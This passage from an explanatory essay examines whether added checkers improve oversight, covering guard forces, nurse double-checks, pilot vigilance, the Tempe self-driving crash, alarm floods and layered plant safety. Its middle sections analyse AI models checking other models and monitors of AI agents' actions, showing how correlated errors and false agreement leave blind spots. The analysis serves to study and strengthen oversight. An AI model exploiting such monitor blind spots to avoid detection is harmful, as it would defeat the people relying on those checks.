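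Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepted that guards affect one another but questioned how much. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's numerical model of shirking. One guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everybody's individual chance. Bunn thought it more plausible that each addition multiplies everyone's chance by a constant. These are the resulting chances that at least one guard succeeds:

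| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards comes from the subtraction. Bunn remarks that many sites around the world use large guard forces, which suggests that experienced people don't expect such a collapse. He also gives reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. A larger force can also put two people wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe. One traitor is a serious problem in a force of five but may make little difference in a force of 20.

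Bunn adds dangers that Sagan did not mention, including tired guards on longer shifts and hurried background checks. He mainly proposes replacing arguments from first principles with data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already stage.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer, with managers who keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. The results supported two of them. Infiltration made security fall as managers added guards, and shirking made the system inefficient and the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation, in which managers opened more risky facilities whenever security looked good, did not reduce security by itself, but it left so little margin that infiltration could easily make the system insecure.

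Much of this result depends on the model's assumptions. In the conference version of the paper, Ghaffarzadegan lets each guard's effectiveness fall no lower than 55 percent, so a manager can always overcome shirking by hiring enough people. Under these assumptions, 12 guards at a site that needs ten do the work of only 8.4, and it takes about 17 to do the work of ten fully committed guards. The simulation can't show whether real guards behave this way, but it suggests that more supervision could help. When managers in the model expanded supervision in step with the number of guards, security stayed close to the desired level.

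### Does a second person catch the first one's mistake?

In 2000, Linda Skitka and colleagues tested whether a second person reduces errors. Students worked in a simulated cockpit, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Crews and individuals were equally likely to miss events that the aid failed to report, and equally likely to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it. If the two crew members had noticed problems independently, crews would have missed far fewer events than individuals did. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong advice, but no less likely to miss events. Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and others found much the same with professional pilots a year later.

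A common cause explains this just as well as shirking does. Both crew members looked at the same aid and had the same reason to trust it, much as the two NATS computers read the same plan. A second person is more useful if they look at different evidence, or look at the same evidence before learning what the first person or the machine has concluded.

Hospitals provide the best field evidence, because many require two nurses to check certain drugs. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. Double-checks were mandatory for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses nearly always did some form of check. But only 36 of the checks were independent. In more than 90 percent of cases, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer, for instance by reading out the dose and asking for agreement. Mandatory double-checks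 were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, errors were less likely. They may have picked the doses that worried them and checked those more carefully, though the study could not establish the reason.

A simulation by Amy Douglass and colleagues (2018) was more favourable to double-checking. They randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to check drugs singly or together, and planted two errors. Double-checking raised detection of a wrong vial from 54 to 100 percent, and of a wrong dose for the patient's weight from 9 to 33 percent. The sample was small and the nurses knew they were in a study, but the results suggest that a second person can help considerably when the check is actually done. Even so, two-thirds of the pairs who checked together missed the wrong dose.

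A rule that requires two signatures does not by itself provide two checks. The same problem could arise under the EU's AI Act, which requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications separately. Whether they work separately matters at least as much as how many people there are.

### Is one AI model an independent check on another?

Companies increasingly use one language model to check another's work, because models are much cheaper than people. Even models from different companies learn from much the same text, so they may be less independent than they seem.

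*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. As models improve, they make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes may be common to all of them.

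Shared errors undermine voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the vote discarded it whenever only a minority of models chose it.

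Code written by language models shows a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming problems to twelve models. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which was 44 percent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24 percent of the possible gain. Asking a model for unconventional solutions made almost no difference, and failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, where a check would be most useful. Several of the models were small or old, so the percentages may not apply to the best current ones.

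For oversight, the worst case is that both models accept something false, because then nobody raises an objection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this *false agreement*. If each model accepts a false claim with probability p and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept it) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When errors are rare, p² is negligible and the result is close to ρp. The correlation ρ then plays the same role as β in the shutdown example. A checker whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the first model's would miss about three in ten of that model's rare errors, even if the checker is very accurate.

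Gorbett and colleagues measured these quantities in 15 models with openly available weights. They read the models' judgements from both internal activity and written answers. By one method of reading the internal activity, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. By another method, false agreement rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

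The formula shows why. If both models accept 20 percent of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but cutting each model's error rate to 15 percent reduces false agreement to 6.8 percent. A more accurate checker from the same family may therefore be better than a less accurate one from another family. The correlation matters more when errors are rare, because false agreement is then nearly proportional to it, and the same drop in correlation would remove more than a quarter of false agreement. The measurements come from models that were often wrong, so the correlation for rare, serious errors remains uncertain.

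Each extra checker adds less than a full independent check. Gorbett and colleagues cite an estimate by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provides about as much independent information as two independent votes.

People can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, when asked separately, both accept that 61 is more than 72, they must share an error. Counting such cases gives a minimum for how often the models agree on something false. But the test misses models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, and training a model to be consistent makes its errors harder to catch this way.

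One model is therefore a partial check on another. Disagreement between them is a good reason to ask a person, just as it was a good reason to turn the signals red at Gothenburg. But if each model has an error rate of 20 percent and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, a person who looks only at disagreements will see about half of the false claims that a given model accepts. To find more, the checker needs evidence that the first model did not use. It could run the code instead of only reading it, or look up the Colombian statute instead of relying on memory.

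## How well do people watch automation that rarely fails?

A person who only settles disagreements between AI models has less to do as the models improve, and so gets less practice at judging them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in process plants and argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its operator.

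She argues that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator whatever proved too hard to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of tasks, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer uses. Experienced operators can bring a process to a new level quickly with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and correct themselves repeatedly. Someone who has watched an automated plant for a long time may have become inexperienced again, and may be unable to tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged a correction. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Yet an operator who must take over probably faces an unusual fault, and so needs more skill than average. Bainbridge reported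 a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills.

According to Bainbridge, even highly motivated people can keep their attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms therefore have to do the basic monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

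Bainbridge considered monitoring jobs among the worst, because they are very boring yet carry great responsibility. At one plant, operators on the night shift would switch the process to manual unless managers were present. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

### Half an hour at the clock

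The half-hour limit comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators on anti-submarine patrol could keep a good watch. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step a second. The pointer jumped two steps twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the watcher had to press a key each time. Watchers missed about one double jump in six in the first half hour, and more than one in four in each half hour after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*.

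Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Mackworth's watchers still caught more than two-thirds of the double jumps at the end of two hours. But a double jump came every two and a half minutes on average, while the operator of a reliable plant may wait months for a serious fault. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures miss more targets when targets are rare. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

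Automation can also weaken monitoring by leaving people free to attend to something else. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than those whose routine switched.

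When monitoring was the only task, however, participants caught the failures very efficiently for half an hour, whether or not the reliability varied. They did less well when they had other work and the automation's reliability was constant. The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, so it does not directly show that rarer failures are harder to catch. Wolfe's result is better evidence for that, though it comes from searching pictures, not supervising a machine.

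### Do unused skills fade?

During a colonoscopy, doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark possible growths on the screen. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres used the AI on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after the AI arrived. In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 patients they examined without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

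This was an observational study, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra workload might have caused the drop (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025).

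With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients. This is also below the original 28.4 percent, although the difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could have lowered detection both with and without the AI. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average and still performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI left them less motivated and less focused when it was off. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably does part of a job, doctors practise that part less and give more attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel lining. On this view, the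 change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a published reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians apart from this study.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing instrument failures. The results support Bainbridge's concern about operators losing knowledge and diagnostic skill more than her concern about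 them losing manual control.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself under the supervision of a driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

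| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and begins a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up about a second before impact |
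| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her. Its sensors had detected her in plenty of time, but the software discarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her, so it could not track her steady movement across the road. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its drivers for this and they encountered it routinely.

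Uber had added the one-second delay to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. No alert sounded when the delay began. If the strongest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software would not use it even to soften the impact. Uber expected the driver to handle such emergencies.

The driver's phone was streaming a television show. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down toward where she had put the phone. Her longest glance down lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road, during her first circuit of the route that night. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and avoid the crash.

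The driver had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she had taken over three seconds later. Such warnings may have encouraged her to believe that the car would alert her whenever she needed to take over, but this time the warning came only a fifth of a second before impact.

Three company decisions had removed other safeguards. First, Uber had set Volvo's emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the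 other three.

Second, Uber had stopped sending two people in each car. Until the autumn of 2017, one person sat ready to take over while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and installed a tablet that made recording easier. This change allowed the company to run more cars.

Third, the company rarely watched the recordings from its driver-facing cameras. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 drivers using their phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed nine. But it usually checked the recordings only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings.

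The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of protection against complacency as contributing factors. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

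Exhausted vigilance does not explain this crash well, because the driver had put the phone in place before setting off and had been on public roads for less than 40 minutes. Her behaviour was closer to that of the participants in the flight simulation, who also had something else to do while the automation worked, but she had chosen her other task herself, against company rules.

### Is "complacency" the right word?

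The NTSB called the driver's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Some researchers object to the term. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first working out how often the operator should have looked. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, because they cannot look everywhere at once.

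A simple calculation illustrates the point. Suppose an operator looks at a machine once every T hours, and each look costs g in lost attention to other work. The machine fails λ times an hour on average, and each failure does damage at a rate of c per hour until the operator notices it. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 on average, so the total cost per hour is

g/T + λcT/2.

This is lowest when T = √(2g/λc). If the machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval between looks becomes ten times longer. The operator then takes ten times as long to notice each failure, but the total damage still falls by 90 percent because failures are a hundred times rarer. An experimenter who measured only how late the operator noticed a failure might call this complacency, even though the operator was looking at the best interval.

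The calculation does not excuse the driver in Tempe. It assumes that damage builds up gradually, but a car can kill someone within seconds of a hazard appearing. A driver with two to four seconds to respond cannot sensibly look at a phone for 26 seconds. The calculation also assumes that the same person bears both the effort of looking and the damage from failures. In Tempe, other people on the road bore much of the risk of the driver watching a television show.

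Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a different objection in 2004. They argued that words like "complacency" only relabel what happened, since an investigator can always say that someone who missed something was complacent. The useful findings from Tempe are the specific ones, such as the unwatched recordings, because the company could act on them.

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate boredom. Mackworth's clock meant nothing to the people watching it, while a control-room operator can talk to colleagues and knows what a fault could do. Still, researchers have found declining vigilance in more realistic tasks, including detecting intrusions into computer networks, operating semi-automated trains and controlling industrial processes. Experiments may also make monitoring look easier than it is, because participants know that the session will end soon and that something will probably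 happen before then. The direction of the effect is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages.

### Which remedies help?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy tested a similar idea in a flight simulation. Participants took back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes, and were better at catching failures after the automation resumed. This is good evidence that a short period of manual work can restore attention, but it provides little evidence about keeping skills over years.

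The Polish study is less encouraging, because if AI caused the drop in detection, working without it on many days did not prevent the drop. Such practice may also harm patients, since the doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred when the AI was off than when it was on. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend deliberate practice without AI, either in routine work or in simulation, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. The records would at least make a decline visible. Simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training to concentrate on general strategies.

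Inserting test events lets people see rare targets more often. At airports, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and tells the screeners whether they caught them. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people detect rare targets afterwards. The performance of Mackworth's watchers also declined much less when someone told them at once what they had caught or missed.

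Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. Inserting a false weapon into an X-ray image avoids this problem, since the machine still works properly. It also lets managers measure how many threats their staff miss. But testers have to keep these exercises separate from real operations, which Knight Capital failed to do after its weekend exercise.

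Shorter spells of watching work well for simple tasks. When Mackworth's watchers alternated half an hour at the clock with half an hour of rest, their performance did not decline. After the Tempe crash, Uber cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four, with a compulsory break after two. This probably reduces fatigue, but attention can decline well before two hours are up, and the crash came only 19 minutes after the car had last begun to drive itself. Half-hour turns would also work badly in a control room. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, so with half-hour turns they could spend as long catching up as watching.

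Giving operators an active task helps only if it directs their attention to the right place. Copying numbers into a log doesn't do this, and Uber's tablet sometimes required the driver to look away from the road. Extra checking can also hurt performance. Bainbridge cited a study in which operators did worse with computer assistance because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

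When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car, so the driver only had to watch the road and take over in an emergency. It also installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. These changes address what went wrong in Tempe more directly than a shorter shift does, and the chime works even if a supervisor has no time to watch recordings.

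A camera can show where drivers are looking but not what they expect to happen. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported a test-track experiment in which 76 people drove cars with highly reliable assisted driving. At the end, the vehicle ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary object. Twenty-one drivers hit it, even though they had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Many had expected the car to deal with it.

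Bainbridge advised that an operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the radar and braking conflicts so that Volvo's emergency braking, which can stop the car even if the driver is watching television, could stay on while Uber's software was driving.

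## What do several layers of monitoring add?

Automatic emergency braking adds a layer of protection in case a car's driver doesn't brake in time. Chemical plants have relied on such layers for decades, for example to protect against overfilling a pressure vessel. An automatic controller normally keeps the level near its target by adjusting a valve. If the level rises anyway, an alarm sounds and an operator looks for the cause. If the operator doesn't correct it, an automatic shutdown, or *trip*, stops the flow into the vessel. If the pressure still climbs, a relief valve opens before the vessel bursts, and a low wall around the vessel, or *bund*, contains any spill.

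The thresholds for successive layers have to be spaced apart. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents as operators of a simulated chemical process, sets its alarm thresholds so that a worsening fault triggers an alarm, then an interlock and finally a plant stop. An alarm clears only when the reading has fallen some way below the threshold, so a reading that hovers at the limit does not trigger it repeatedly. Acknowledging an alarm does not change the process.

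Layers also differ in what they need to work. A bund works without power or people, while an alarm needs a sensor, electricity and somebody with time to respond. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, warns that protection such as emergency cooling depends heavily on utilities and so may be especially vulnerable to common-cause failure.

### Giving each layer a number

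Engineers use *layer-of-protection analysis* to estimate how often all the layers will fail together. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) describes it as combining the frequency of the triggering event with each layer's probability of failing on demand. In the simplest case, engineers multiply these numbers.

Suppose the level controller fails once in ten years. This is close to the best rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary control system, one failure in 100,000 hours (about 11 years). HSE's typical figure for an operator is one failure in ten demands. The other two figures in this table are assumptions.

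| Layer | Chance of failing on demand | How often trouble gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| **Controller** | | Once in 10 years |
| **Alarm and operator** | 1 in 10 | Once in 100 years |
| **Automatic trip** | 1 in 100 | Once in 10,000 years |
| **Relief valve** | 1 in 100 | Once in 1,000,000 years |

Multiplying assumes independent failures, so in teaching material from Purdue University, a layer gets credit only if it is independent of the other layers and of whatever started the problem. It must also target the particular hazard, cut the risk at least tenfold and leave a record that can be audited. Suppose the controller failed because its level sensor stuck. If the alarm uses the same sensor, it will not sound, so it gets no credit and the estimate becomes once in 100,000 years. If the trip uses that sensor too, the estimate becomes once in 1,000 years, although the drawing of the plant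 still shows the same number of layers.

Under the rules, an analyst may credit the operator only once, however many alarms the console has, and may not count training as a layer. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011) reports that some companies give operators no credit, partly because it is hard to measure the human error rate at a particular site. HSE thinks a failure rate of one in 100 may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, if a company claims that an alarm and its operator reduce risk more than tenfold, the whole arrangement, including the sensor and the person, must meet the standard for automatic safety systems.

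An operator who fails one time in ten is a weaker layer than a good trip, but is still useful because the other nine times the operator corrects the problem without stopping production. The trip then has to work less often.

### A hundred harmful actions in a million

A level alarm only compares a reading with a threshold. Other monitors have to classify actions, such as payments or an AI agent's commands, as harmful or harmless, and they will flag some harmless ones. Suppose 100 of a million actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 95 percent of the harmful actions and 1 percent of the harmless ones. It will flag 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of its 10,094 alarms will be real. Someone who spends a minute on each alarm will need about 168 hours.

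A company could add a second monitor of the same quality and act only when both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, both will flag about 100 harmless actions (0.01 × 0.01 × 999,900) and 90 harmful ones (0.95 × 0.95 × 100). Reviewing these alarms takes about three hours instead of 168, but the pair misses five more harmful actions than one monitor does. The second monitor needs to examine only what the first has flagged, so it can be slower and more expensive. If the company instead acted when either monitor raised an alarm, it would catch almost all 100 harmful actions but nearly double its false alarms.

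Shared blind spots change these figures. The last column assumes that the two monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.3, and uses the same formula as for two AI models that accept the same false claim:

| Act when | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| **One monitor flags (no second monitor)** | 10,094 alarms, 95 real | |
| **Both flag** | 190 alarms, 90 real | 3,161 alarms, 92 real |
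| **Either flags** | 19,998 alarms, almost 100 real | 17,027 alarms, 98 real |

Correlated errors do the most harm to the rule that both monitors must agree. The monitors now often flag the same harmless actions, so the rule produces about 3,070 false alarms instead of 100. The figures for harmful actions barely change, but only because the table assumes that each monitor still catches 95 percent of them. If ten of the 100 harmful actions are of a new kind that neither monitor can recognize, no way of combining the two will catch more than 90.

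False alarms also affect how people respond to real ones. In experiments published in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most participants' response rate roughly matched the percentage of alarms that were true. A reviewer who did this with the single monitor would act on about one of its 95 real alarms. If two independent monitors must agree, nearly half of the alarms are real, and the same reviewer would act on about 43 of the 90 real ones. Requiring agreement could therefore prevent many more harmful actions, even though it detects fewer.

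Hospital alarms have a similar problem. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites a study by Lawless that recorded 2,176 alarms over seven days in a children's intensive care unit. About 68 percent were false, and staff had set off another 26 percent while handling patients or equipment. Only 5 percent led to a change in treatment.

When an event is very rare, every alarm may be false. *Automated surveillance of 911 call data* describes a system that searched emergency calls for signs of contaminated drinking water. It raised 85 alarms between January 2008 and May 2009, and none was real. Public health officials thought five alarms a month was too many, so the system's developers studied the past alarms to find a stricter rule. From these records they could work out how many false alarms a rule would remove, but not how many real incidents it would miss, because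 the system had never detected one.

### Five hours at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. HSE's 1997 investigation report traced how an explosion followed about five hours later.

The storm interrupted the flow through a series of vessels that separated the products of a cracking unit. Automatic controllers closed the outlet valves to keep liquid in the vessels. When the flow returned, the outlet valve of one vessel, the debutaniser, stayed shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept entering but could not leave by its normal route. As the pressure rose, relief valves opened as intended and sent material towards the flare, a tall burner that disposes of unwanted gas.

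On its way to the flare, the material passed through a drum that catches liquid. Texaco had modified the drum's pumping system without fully assessing the change, and the pumps could not empty it fast enough. Meanwhile, operators tried to drain the debutaniser by another route, which sent liquid towards a gas compressor. The compressor shut down automatically to prevent damage, so the gas it normally handled went to the flare as well. This gas swept liquid out of the overfull drum and into a corroded pipe designed only for gas. The pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded at 1:23 p.m. Twenty-six people were injured, none seriously. Repairs cost about £48 million.

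In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system had 2,040 alarms, and 87 percent were high priority, although many only gave information. The flare drum alarm therefore did not stand out.

The displays did not help the operators find the cause either. Besides giving a false valve reading, the screens showed parts of the process in detail but gave no overview of how much material was entering and leaving each vessel. An overview would have shown that far more was entering the debutaniser than leaving it. Instead, the operators dealt with one symptom after another. Their training had not prepared them for a long upset, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

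HSE recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not rely on an operator's response to a control system alarm. The figure of one failure in ten would have been far too optimistic that day, because the upset that created the danger also set off the alarms that hid it. An analyst who treats the operator as an independent layer has to consider what else will be on the screen when the important alarm appears.

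### Ten alarms in ten minutes

EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, published its alarm guide, EEMUA 191, in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 followed. As ABB's *Alarm Management* (2021) explains, the EEMUA guide contains no mandatory requirements, whereas companies can claim to comply with the IEC standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) draws these targets from the three documents:

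- about one alarm every ten minutes on average for each operator console
- no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes
- less than 1 percent of the time in an *alarm flood*, when alarms arrive faster than an operator can manage
- about 5 percent of alarms at high priority, 15 percent at medium and 80 percent at low

An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, act and see the reading recover before the next alarm. At Milford Haven, alarms arrived at 25 times the current limit for an upset.

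The limit after a major upset is much harder to meet than the average. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met the recommended average in normal operation, but that meeting the limit was a challenge. PSA's *Ansvar, kompetanse og vedlikehold av alarmhåndteringssystemer i kontrollrom* (2022) reports that only two of 37 consoles met the limit in a survey described in EEMUA's guide.

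That report, by Norway's petroleum safety regulator, covers 54 control rooms at offshore and onshore facilities. Only 22 percent of the rooms met their companies' own alarm targets, which were generally looser than the standard's, and 39 percent substantially exceeded them. Many kept new alarms largely within target during normal operation, but some had floods of more than 500 alarms in ten minutes. A few companies planned stress management courses for operators with heavy alarm loads, but the regulator pointed out that such courses do not reduce the number of alarms. In its 2026 *Report on alarm management systems in drillers cabins*, the same regulator, now called Havtil, described high alarm rates at several drilling companies.

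Ships do even worse. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, Hemmingsen and Kloch, 2025) analysed engine-room alarms from 11 ships chosen from among the best safety performers. None kept within ten alarms in ten minutes, and the peaks ranged from 21 to 4,691. On one cruise ship, the treatment plant for the spa pools alone produced 97,215 alarms in a year. The standards were written for continuously staffed control rooms, and some of these ships leave their engine rooms unattended for hours, but that difference cannot explain peaks in the thousands.

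Much of the alarm load has ordinary causes. During one week on that cruise ship, one of the researchers and the crew dealt with six of the ten most frequent alarms, which had produced about 21 percent of all alarms in the previous six months. Two of the ten came from incorrectly fitted valves in the steam plant, whose controllers worked in reverse as a result. Simply removing those alarms would have hidden the fault. In Norway, many alarms stayed on because wells or equipment were out of use, and PSA recommends software that suppresses an alarm when the state of the plant makes it irrelevant. The software must restore the alarm when the equipment restarts.

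### Holes in the layers

The psychologist James Reason compared layers of defence to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which open, close and move, and an accident happens when holes in every slice line up. Some holes come from *active failures*, the errors of people operating the system, such as trying to keep the unit at Milford Haven running. Others come from *latent conditions*, which designers and managers may have created years before. The modified pumps, the corroded pipe and the badly chosen alarm priorities were all latent conditions.

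Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how likely each layer is to fail. The estimate may be too low if a common cause, such as a cut in the maintenance budget, weakens several layers.

Having many layers can also make faults harder to notice. When one layer fails, another usually prevents any visible harm, so nobody repairs the first. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen called this the fallacy of defence in depth. The main remedy is regular testing. Suppose a trip develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average. If staff test it every year, a fault lasts about six months before they find it, and the trip is out of action about 1 percent of the time. If they test it every ten years, this rises to about 9 percent, and the trip reduces risk only about tenfold instead of a hundredfold.

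### Can a safeguard cause the accident?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however many safeguards they have. In these systems, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand, which he called *interactive complexity*. These systems are also *tightly coupled*, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Since a safeguard is another part, it can add to both problems.

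The Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit is his clearest example. Its builders added zirconium plates late in construction as a safety measure. In 1966 one came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

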